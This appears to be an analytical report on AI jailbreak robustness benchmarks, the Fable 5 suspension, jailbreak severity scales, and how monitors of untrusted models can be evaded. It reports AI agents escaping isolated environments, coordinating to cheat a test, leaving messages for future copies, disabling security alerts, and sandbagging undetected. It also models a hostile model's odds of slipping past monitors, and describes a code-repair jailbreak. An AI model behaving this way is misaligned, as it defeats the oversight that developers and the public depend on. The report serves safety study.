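|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

For cyberattacks alone, the cost for Grok 4.5 fell to $24. Expertise made a large difference against the two weaker models. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert mostly did better on the same weak points that random search had found, despite not tailoring the combinations to a particular model.

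The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. Someone starting from nothing would also have to build them, while someone with the expert's experience could pay much less than $58. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would actually cost.

The $14,000 figure is a lower bound, whereas the $58 is an estimate. FAR.AI found jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and could estimate what they cost, but it found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. To illustrate how such a bound works, if 1,000 random attempts all fail, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such attempts would succeed, so a success should take more than 330 attempts on average. Such a bound holds only for attackers who draw from the same collection of attacks in the same way, so someone with a better method might spend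 far less than $14,000.

FAR.AI's staff checked 600 responses by hand and found that its automated graders had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. The true number of jailbreaks is therefore probably higher than the graders' count. The graders did not check whether the answers were accurate, so the results measure how often a model complied, not how much it would have helped someone build a weapon.

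FAR.AI used the same collection of attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under the standard, a model must not give reliable, usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks in response to these jailbreaks or others easily derived from them. This requires only defences that several developers already use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the models they buy to meet the standard, and use the results to decide which models need closer testing. FAR.AI says that a model that fails the standard is behind the state of the art, but that a model may meet it and still be insecure.

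### Why GPT-5.6 Sol passed one test and failed another

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the UK institute found one in every round. The same thing happened with GPT-5.5.

The most important difference is probably that the institute's experts could adapt, whereas FAR.AI used only attacks written in advance. A developer can prepare for common tricks and combinations of them much more easily than for an expert who studies the defence for six hours and looks for something it does not cover.

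The tests also differed in what the attacker could do. FAR.AI sent each model one message, sometimes with prepared follow-ups, and scored the replies. The institute tested GPT-5.5 as an agent working over many turns, which gives an attacker more places to hide a request and more ways to split it up. The institute may also have had better access than an ordinary customer. In separate tests of whether GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage research, OpenAI let the institute read the model's full reasoning. A jailbreaker with the same access could see how close each attempt came to working.

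The institute and FAR.AI may also have tested different safeguards. The institute tested the model before launch, and OpenAI took measures against the attacks it reported. OpenAI then gave the model to a small group of trusted partners and continued testing before the wider release. FAR.AI tested it in the week of 13 July, a few days after OpenAI published the final system card, so it may have faced safeguards that the institute's work had already improved. The shared model name is weak evidence that the safeguards were the same. By August, OpenAI had two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in use at once, though it said that both had the same safeguards.

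Different safeguards probably don't fully explain why the two results differ, since the institute expected to find more jailbreaks after the repairs. The results are compatible if GPT-5.6 Sol resists most attacks assembled from public material but not attacks from a skilled team that adapts to the model.

Anyone who uses a robustness score as evidence should therefore find out who attacked the model, whether they could adapt their attacks, which version they tested, and what counted as success. Failing a test that takes little effort is strong evidence that a model is weak, because real attackers can run the same test, but passing one is much weaker evidence that it is strong. FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol is reassuring about amateurs who copy prompts from a forum. It is little evidence of how the model would hold up against a well-funded criminal group, for which the institute's result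 is more relevant.

### Prompt injection and Gray Swan's tracker

OpenAI's results on prompt injection show clear progress against known attacks. On a test with instructions hidden in search results and other tool output, its models' scores rose from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 to 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol, where 1 is perfect. On an older test, with instructions hidden in the services an assistant connects to, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 1.000, so that test can no longer measure improvement. In August 2026, OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, a model it trains to invent new attacks by practising against other models.

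Zou argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that tests with fixed attacks give a false sense of security. Contests with human attackers avoid this problem. In one organised by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes, people tried to take over an AI agent by hiding instructions in material it would read. They also had to keep the user from noticing. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and that no model withstood them all. Each person made nearly 600 attacks on average, so the result is better evidence of whether a successful attack exists than of how quickly somebody would find it.

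On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 benchmarks. For prompt injection, it shows how often an attacker takes over the agent within 15 attacks. According to iAfrica, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with Anthropic's models close behind, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a figure for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The last column of the table shows what each result would mean for a single attack.

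| Model | Taken over within 15 attacks | Success rate per attack, if attacks are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | 0.16% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | 0.17% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | 6.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | 17.4% |

The attack success rate within 15 attempts is about 40 times as high for the worst model as for the best, but the rate per attempt is more than 100 times as high. Counting success within a fixed number of attempts makes the gap look smaller because the rate for a weak model cannot go above 100%.

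Because the test stopped at 15 attacks, it also doesn't show how Gemini 4 Argon would do against a more patient attacker. If the attacks are independent, 150 of them would succeed in about 21% of cases. But the 2.3% could instead come from a few cases in which the model fails almost every time, while it never fails in the rest, and then 150 attacks would do no better than 15. The difference matters to a company deploying the model, which could find and remove a few bad cases but could not easily stop an attacker who only needs more time.

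A good score on prompt injection also does not mean that a model's misuse safeguards are strong, because those safeguards have to withstand the user rather than an outsider. Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, and the UK institute found something similar when its experts kept working on GPT-5.6.

Gray Swan sells security to AI developers and works with several of them, but says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the reporting. It developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model came last on prompt injection, so those results show no sign that it favoured its partner.

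### The best developers and the rest

Attacks on the best-defended models are getting harder. Anthropic and OpenAI introduced layered defences for released models in May and July 2025. In tests by FAR.AI and others, their 2026 safeguards held up much better than the earlier ones but were still imperfect.

There is less evidence of progress across the industry. FAR.AI's expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in the newer Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, the expert found about as many as before or more, and random search found more overall. The developer seems to have fixed one problem without improving the model's defences in general. The 94.3% rate for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, published at the end of 2026, shows that a new model can still have very little resistance to prompt injection.

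Who is at risk determines whether the best or the worst models matter more. A company that deploys an AI agent can choose a model that resists prompt injection, so it benefits directly when the best models improve. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes that publishing the scores will make developers compete on safety, which is plausible where customers are harmed by choosing a vulnerable model.

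People who want to misuse AI can choose which model to attack, so if Claude Fable 5 refuses a request, they can try Grok 4.5. FAR.AI concludes that the models' combined security depends heavily on the weakest one an attacker can reach. If all four models in its comparison could do the job equally well, raising the cost of breaking Fable 5 from $14,000 to $1 million would not protect anyone, because an attacker could still break the weakest model for $58. Better safeguards are useful to the extent that the best-defended models can do dangerous things that the others cannot.

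## Does a narrow jailbreak count as failure? The Fable 5 suspension and severity ratings

In June 2026, a US government order over a jailbreak led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and gave users nothing they could not get from weaker models. A senior adviser to the president replied that no jailbreak of such a capable model could be minor. Anthropic then proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, and an industry group later did the same. The scales were meant to help developers and governments agree on which jailbreaks need urgent action.

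### From release to suspension in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model, to a few partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the release without finding a universal jailbreak.

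Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way around Fable's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw Amazon's findings, described it in a blog post covered by Fortune (2026). Fable refused to review code for security problems but would repair the same code, which required finding the flaws. Anthropic says the model identified several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon reportedly informed Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also spoke to US officials, reportedly about the capabilities of leading models in general.

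On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed Anthropic's improved safeguards. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

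### The government's reasons

Anthropic says the directive did not explain the security concern in any detail. Much of what is public about the government's reasons comes from a 13 June post by David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, which Tom's Hardware summarises in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way through the safeguards that separate Fable from Mythos's cyber capabilities. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. According to Sacks, the administration then acted "reluctantly" and would lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak.

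Anthropic had called the jailbreak narrow. Sacks answered that it is hard to call a bypass anything but serious if it lets someone operate a cyberweapon. His argument is about the ability that the safeguards block. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only the safeguards keep that ability from Fable's users, so a bypass is more worrying than the same bypass in a weak model, even if the first people to use it do little with it.

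The government may have had other reasons too. An executive order of 2 June had set up a supposedly voluntary process for reviewing new models, and The Decoder, citing Axios, reports that officials resented Anthropic for releasing Fable 5 without waiting for it. Semafor reported a suspicion in the White House that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon, though Sacks denied that earlier disputes had played a part. If any of these reasons mattered much, an agreed severity rating for the jailbreak would not have prevented the suspension.

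### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models to find out what Amazon's technique added. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the code that exploited one of those flaws. Moussouris also said the technique did not unlock Mythos's most powerful abilities. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), she described the prompts as designed to support defensive work.

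These tests show that Amazon's researchers gained nothing on the code they tried. But Anthropic says the flaws it saw demonstrated were minor, fairly simple and already known, so we would expect other models to find them too. The same technique might have led Fable to flaws that only Fable can find, which is closer to what Sacks feared. To settle this, testers would have to use the technique on code whose flaws weaker models miss. Anthropic says the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", which does not rule out that it could have.

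Anthropic's second argument was that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release a new one. The tests described earlier support this. The UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which was on the market when the government acted against Fable 5, whereas *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported none for Fable 5. The government could reasonably hold a more dangerous model to a stricter standard, but some model must be able to meet that standard, and no model can meet a ban on all jailbreaks.

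The suspension also hurt security by taking Mythos 5 away from approved partners, who were using it to find and fix flaws without needing a jailbreak. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi argued that defenders lost time in a race against attackers each day they went without Mythos.

### What the new classifier fixed

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. In a very small share of cases, the model may still give some information, but Anthropic says it is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Users had already complained that the first version of Fable 5 was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

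Two weeks earlier, Moussouris had written that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would only make the model worse for defenders. She was at least partly right about the harm to defenders. Whether she was right that the weakness can't be fixed depends on what counts as a fix. The 99% figure covers only the technique Amazon reported, not variations on it. Finding a flaw and repairing it are nearly the same task, so a classifier that allows repairs will probably always let some flaw-finding through.

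Blocking the technique does not take much away from an attacker either. When the classifier stops a request, Fable passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the flaws described in Amazon's report. The block is more useful if the technique would also have worked on harder flaws, since Opus 4.8 might miss those.

Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers did not think Amazon's finding showed that the original safeguards were weak. They could still have wanted this one hole closed, but it is hard to see why it would then justify an emergency order.

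### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic complained that developers had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and that governments had none for deciding when to step in. In July 2026, it published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, on which it had been working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The highest score, 4, is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences. The score is lower if much of the output is wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good parts.
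- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks, and one that takes months of specialist work gets 0.

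The total determines a level from CJS-0, which Anthropic calls "Informational", through low, medium and high to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If $g$, $b$, $w$ and $d$ are the scores on the four axes, in the order above, and $B$ converts a total into a level, then

$$\text{provisional level} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } g = 0 \\ B(g + b + w + d) & \text{if } g > 0 \end{cases}$$

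A jailbreak with no capability gain therefore rates CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known it is. For other jailbreaks, reviewers can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They can raise it, for example, if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with others.

The option to raise the severity level matters most for narrow jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that even limited jailbreaks are dangerous in high-risk fields. A technique that finds one critical flaw in widely used software could do enormous damage despite scoring 0 for breadth, and Anthropic gives such a flaw as a reason to raise the level.

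On Anthropic's test results, Amazon's jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 because it provided no capability gain. The rating would be the same even though the technique was easy to use and newspapers soon described it. Anthropic, whose model had just been suspended, therefore proposed a scale that gives the cause of the suspension the lowest rating. Anyone with access to the other models can repeat the comparison, so the result doesn't rest on Anthropic's word alone, but Anthropic chose to make capability gain decisive.

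Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk uses that Fable should block. Yet it described Amazon's finding as a minor intrusion into its safety margin, even though the model had written code to exploit a flaw. The finding looks like a high-risk failure when judged by what the model did, and looks minor only in comparison with other models.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. It imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find this flaw, and rates how severe that jailbreak would be at different dates.

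| | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Other tools that can find the flaw | None, by assumption | Every scanner |
| Capability gain | Above 0 | 0 |
| Other three axes | Count towards the level | Make no difference |
| Provisional level | Above CJS-0 | CJS-0 |

In 2021, the jailbreak could plausibly have rated a 4 for capability gain, since it would have given an attacker something that no other tool could find and that could do severe damage. The same jailbreak on the same model now rates zero. Anthropic says the level changes "because the baseline moved", where the baseline is what an attacker could do without the jailbreak.

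Log4Shell is an easy case for a moving baseline because the danger fell as well. Once the flaw was public, software makers could repair it and companies could scan their systems for it, so an attacker who learns about it today has far fewer places to use it. But the baseline also moves when a rival releases a model that is just as good at finding undiscovered flaws, and in that case no repairs have reduced the danger.

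### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* compares the framework to CVSS, the standard system for rating the severity of software flaws, and calls the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's scale. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

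The framework scores a jailbreak on four components, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure how serious the jailbreak is, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely someone is to use it. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical.

| Component | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing tools or models offer | Performance similar to that of the model without safeguards |
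| Capability scope | One action or target only | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, with no redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs constant guidance from an expert | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs very large computing costs, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain again limits the final rating. The Forum treats it as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, so a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools cannot rate highly. For example, attackers can already pay a black-market service to flood a website with traffic until it fails, so a jailbreak that helps with this scores zero unless it makes the attack better than what is for sale.

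A zero means that the developer should handle the jailbreak through its ordinary policies and security ratings. The Forum stresses that it does not mean the jailbreak is harmless. This distinction would have been useful in June, when Anthropic and the government argued as if a jailbreak had to be either a reason for recall or no real problem.

The two scales define the highest capability gain differently. Anthropic compares the output with the work of human experts, while the Forum compares it with what the same model could do without safeguards. Earlier tests showed that some jailbreaks make a model much less capable. Such a jailbreak should score below 3 on the Forum's scale even if the weakened model still greatly helps an attacker, but it could get Anthropic's top score if the output remained good enough to speed up experts.

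### When rival models improve

Suppose criminals cause $10 million of damage a year with existing tools, and a jailbreak of the best model would let them cause $50 million. The jailbreak adds $40 million, so it should rate highly. A year later, several rival models offer the same capabilities, and criminals cause $50 million of damage without the jailbreak. The jailbreak now adds nothing and rates zero, even though annual damage has grown fivefold.

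The low rating is still right for some purposes. A developer with two jailbreaks to fix should start with the one that gives attackers something new, since fixing the other would prevent little harm. But a government that saw ratings fall from year to year could easily conclude that AI was becoming safer, when ratings had fallen because more models had become dangerous. To avoid this mistake, it would need to record separately what the baseline allows.

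Rival companies can also lower the severity ratings of each other's jailbreaks. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models, and someone finds a jailbreak for each. If a jailbroken rival counts as an existing tool, both jailbreaks score zero and neither company has an urgent reason to act, although together they could remove the capability from the market. The scales could prevent this by counting only what other models do without a jailbreak. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 passes that stricter test, because Anthropic said the other models found the flaws without any bypass. This rule would not help once an open-weight model has the capability, since nobody can withdraw the model.

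The choice between Anthropic's relative standard and the absolute one that Sacks's reply implies therefore depends partly on who has to follow it. A company that blocks something every competitor offers inconveniences its own customers and hardly slows attackers, but attackers may lose access entirely if a government makes all developers block it. The absolute standard makes more sense as a rule for the whole industry than as a reason to recall one model. Anthropic also asked for rules that apply equally to all leading developers, though it wants those rules to draw on its relative scale.

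### Failures the scales don't rate

Both scales cover only cyberattacks, so a jailbreak that produced instructions for a biological weapon would have to be rated on another scale. Neither accounts for how likely the developer is to notice the attacker. A technique that takes 500 attempts and sets off an alarm each time is much less dangerous than one that takes 500 undetected attempts, but the scales reflect only the effort.

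These ratings also fit poorly where a model is dangerous because of its access to other systems. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that companies should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, more than by the technique behind it. If an attacker uses an email to hijack an office assistant and make it send out customer records, the attacker gains the assistant's permissions, not a new skill. Those permissions vary between companies, so no single rating of the technique could cover them all.

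The scales are even less suited to an untrusted model that gets past a monitor inside the company that built the model. Capability gain has no clear meaning there, because the model already has the capability and the monitor is meant to prevent its use. The attacker's other tools are not a sensible baseline, since no other model has the same access to the developer's code and computers. Breadth could also be misleading. A bypass that works for only one kind of change to one program would score close to zero, but it may be enough on its own if that program controls what the monitor records.

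## Does robustness against users carry over to monitors of untrusted models?

A monitor that is no harder to fool than a chatbot's filter could still give much better protection, because a user can usually try again after a failure but an untrusted model may not be able to. It could also give worse protection, because a model that gets past its monitor can do the damage itself.

### A hostile user and a hostile model

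| | Hostile user | Hostile model | Which adversary this favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Hundreds, perhaps over several accounts | Few, if someone acts on the first alarm | User |
| Feedback | Sees whether each request gets an answer | Often learns nothing | User |
| Knowledge of the defence | Publications, and trial and error | The same publications, and perhaps internal code | Model |
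| Skill | Anything from beginner to expert | Every copy is as capable as the best one | Model |
| Cost of being caught | A closed account, sometimes a police report | Shutdown or retraining | User |
| Harm from one success | Usually one step in a longer project | Possibly stolen data or a disabled monitor | Model |

The number of attempts a model gets depends on how the developer uses it. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a model trained for long tasks had more opportunities to take unwanted actions because it was persistent. It also failed in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had not captured. The company paused internal access, then restored limited access with a monitor that follows the whole task.

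A model that writes suspicious code may never learn whether the monitor flagged it, and the next copy of the model normally has no memory of the attempt. But copies can sometimes leave each other messages. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) describes six cases that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. In some, models inserted instructions for future versions of themselves or used software repositories and websites to share information. OpenAI said the cases don't show how often this happens.

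A model that works inside the company may also learn more about the monitor than a user could. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI's staff can give internal models access to Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. OpenAI could remove much of this advantage by denying these models access to the monitor's code and settings.

The model's advantage in skill is less certain. A model that writes excellent code may still be bad at fooling monitors, particularly if it has never practised.

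A developer also learns more from catching a model than from catching a user. Catching one user reveals little about the others, but if one copy of a model tries to disable its monitor, the developer has reason to distrust every copy, since they all have the same weights.

A single success can do much more harm when the attacker is a model than when it is a user. A user usually needs many answers, whereas a coding agent might need to get only one change past its monitor to steal the company's data. Most of the agent's actions offer no such opportunity, so the developer can reserve its strictest checks for the few that do.

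### The chance of success before capture

Suppose a user has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, attempts are independent, and nothing happens after a failure. The chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99\%$$

Now suppose a hostile model has the same 1% chance, but the developer stops it for good the first time it catches it. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds and $c$ the chance that it ends in capture. Any other attempt fails unnoticed, and the model tries again. The chance of succeeding after exactly $k$ unnoticed failures is $(1-p-c)^k p$, so the chance of ever succeeding is

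$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (1-p-c)^k\, p = \frac{p}{p+c}$$

This is the earlier formula for banned users in a slightly different form, with $c$ now measured as a share of all attempts instead of failed ones.

| Success per attempt, $p$ | Capture per attempt, $c$ | Chance of ever succeeding |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 2% |
| 1% | 5% | 17% |
| 20% | 50% | 29% |
| 20% | 5% | 80% |

The user with a 99% chance and the model with a 2% chance face equally fallible safeguards, and their chances differ only because of what happens after a failure. Researchers at Redwood Research argue that imperfect robustness does not defeat AI control, because a hostile model may get very few chances before the developer notices and responds.

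The arithmetic supports this view if capture is much more likely than success. To keep the chance of ever succeeding at 1% or less, $c$ must be at least 99 times $p$. Better detection of failed attempts isn't enough, because the first attempt may succeed before anyone has a reason to intervene. If $p$ is 20%, a monitor that catches every failed attempt still leaves the model a 20% chance of success.

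The model may also be able to choose when to act. A user can keep trying after failed attempts, but a model that expects only one chance would do better to wait for a task on which the monitor is weak. A success rate averaged over many test tasks could then understate the danger. As with user bans, a trick that raises $p$ may also lower $c$, which could raise the chance of success from 2% to 80%.

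### When capture comes too late or changes too little

The formula assumes that a single model acts alone, that its odds are the same on every attempt, and that getting caught stops it immediately and permanently. A 2% chance is reassuring only if the company could recover from a successful attempt.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes them as a collective of hundreds looking for a way to cheat on the test. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), they coordinated through an improvised message board. The incident shows that many copies can act together before anybody stops them. It is not evidence that agents can fool a monitor, because OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors on that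 test.

If 100 copies each make one independent attempt before anyone can respond, and $p$ is 1%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. With $c$ at 50%, the monitor will almost certainly catch some of the attempts, but too late for the developer to stop the others. But copies of the same model may all try the same thing, and then 100 attempts may be little more likely to succeed than one.

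Unread flags reduce $c$. If the monitor flags half of all attempts but staff act on only one flag in ten, $c$ falls from 50% to 5%, and the model's chance rises from 2% to 17%. Staff may have too many false alarms to read, or the alerts may never reach them. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も* reports that a user at OpenAI told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it thought the instruction covered monitoring notices too. The agent wasn't hostile, but the effect on security was the same as if it had been.

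Slow responses also give the model more chances to succeed. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set a target of 30 minutes between the system detecting a concern and sending an alert. For the most serious alerts, staff then have up to 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should otherwise pause the activity. Suppose an agent makes one attempt a minute, with $p$ at 1% and $c$ at 50%. If it keeps going for an hour after its first capture, its chance of success is about 46%, compared with 2% if it is stopped immediately. Most of that hour goes on noticing the problem and deciding what to do, since OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, as IT之家 reports.

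OpenAI was faster than its targets in September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

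The capture therefore led only to a pause. If a hostile model got a new 2% chance after each restart, it would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 35 rounds. At 29% per round, it would need only about two rounds. A developer would normally fix the weakness before restarting, as OpenAI tried to do, so the model's chance should fall each time. It may not fall much if the fix covers only the method the developer caught.

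Whether a 2% chance is acceptable depends on what the model could do if it succeeded. A company can restore a damaged program from a backup, but it can't recover a model's weights once someone outside has a copy. And if the model disables the monitor, $c$ falls to zero for everything it does next. The case for accepting imperfect robustness is weakest for actions like these. The developer needs $p$ to be low on the first attempt, which requires either a monitor that is hard to fool or a barrier that doesn't depend on the monitor's judgment.

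### What OpenAI says about its own monitors

Developers can read their models' reasoning and internal activations, which they can't do with users. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. Reading the reasoning can raise $c$ even if the monitor is no harder to fool, as long as the reasoning reveals what the model is doing.

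GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed that resistance to jailbreaks and ease of monitoring don't necessarily improve together. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol but is harder to monitor. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. It could also sometimes get past the company's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI concludes that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions.

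Forkast (2026) reports that Astra scored 60.9% for control over its reasoning, compared with 16.1% for Sol. The score is based on how well a model follows instructions about its reasoning, so it doesn't measure how often attacks would get past a monitor. In an earlier study, OpenAI judged that such control was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but noted that larger models had more of it.

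According to Fortune (2026), part of Astra's reasoning is also not in natural language, because a new architecture passes information through the same parts of the network repeatedly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues said the first report about this had caused undue alarm.

Some of OpenAI's findings are more reassuring. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, which suggests that the model can evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This could mean that Astra misbehaves less or that its misbehaviour is harder to see. OpenAI's other alignment tests support the first explanation, but the lower number of flags is weaker evidence for it because Astra is harder to monitor than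 Sol.

OpenAI has described a similar problem with training against scheming, in which a model hides its misalignment from its developer. After the training, the model may have stopped scheming or learned to scheme more effectively. This is less of a problem with jailbreaks, because testers can see whether a model answered a forbidden question.

Training can also accidentally make reasoning less informative. If an automated grader sees the reasoning, the model may learn to leave out whatever lowers its score. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that graders saw the reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models, and that Anthropic had made the same mistake. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made monitoring worse, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with its analysis.

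In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines that would keep reasoning hidden from automated graders. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines also call for live monitors that catch as much misbehaviour as possible and can automatically pause a training run. OpenAI wants to support its decisions with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. But it calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

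OpenAI doesn't claim that its monitors would be enough against a hostile model. Its overview of Astra calls alignment the "primary lever" and monitoring an additional layer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment during research either, so it trains its most advanced models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation. These barriers can fail too, as they did in July and September, but a model can't get through them just by getting a monitor to classify its actions as harmless.

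The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, the most official assessment, is consistent with this caution, though it came out in February 2026, before Astra. According to IISD's (2026) summary, technical safeguards are improving but still have significant limitations. Fattahi (2026) adds in another summary that models are learning to distinguish safety tests from real use, which makes the tests less reliable.

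OpenAI's best published result for its newer monitors comes from replaying the July incident. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the real agents broke into Hugging Face. Diario TI points out that OpenAI ran the replay itself and has published no independent validation. OpenAI also strengthened the monitors after learning what the agents had done, and the recorded agents could not adapt to them. The replay is therefore good evidence that OpenAI closed a gap in its coverage, but weak evidence of how well these monitors would catch an agent that tries to avoid them.

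### Which engineering carries over

OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents has much the same structure as Anthropic's cascade of classifiers for users. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes four layers:

- Probes check the model's internal activations for worrying patterns.
- A second model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
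- An investigating agent reconstructs what happened, and can run code in an isolated environment to check the evidence.
- For sensitive work, an automated investigation also compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

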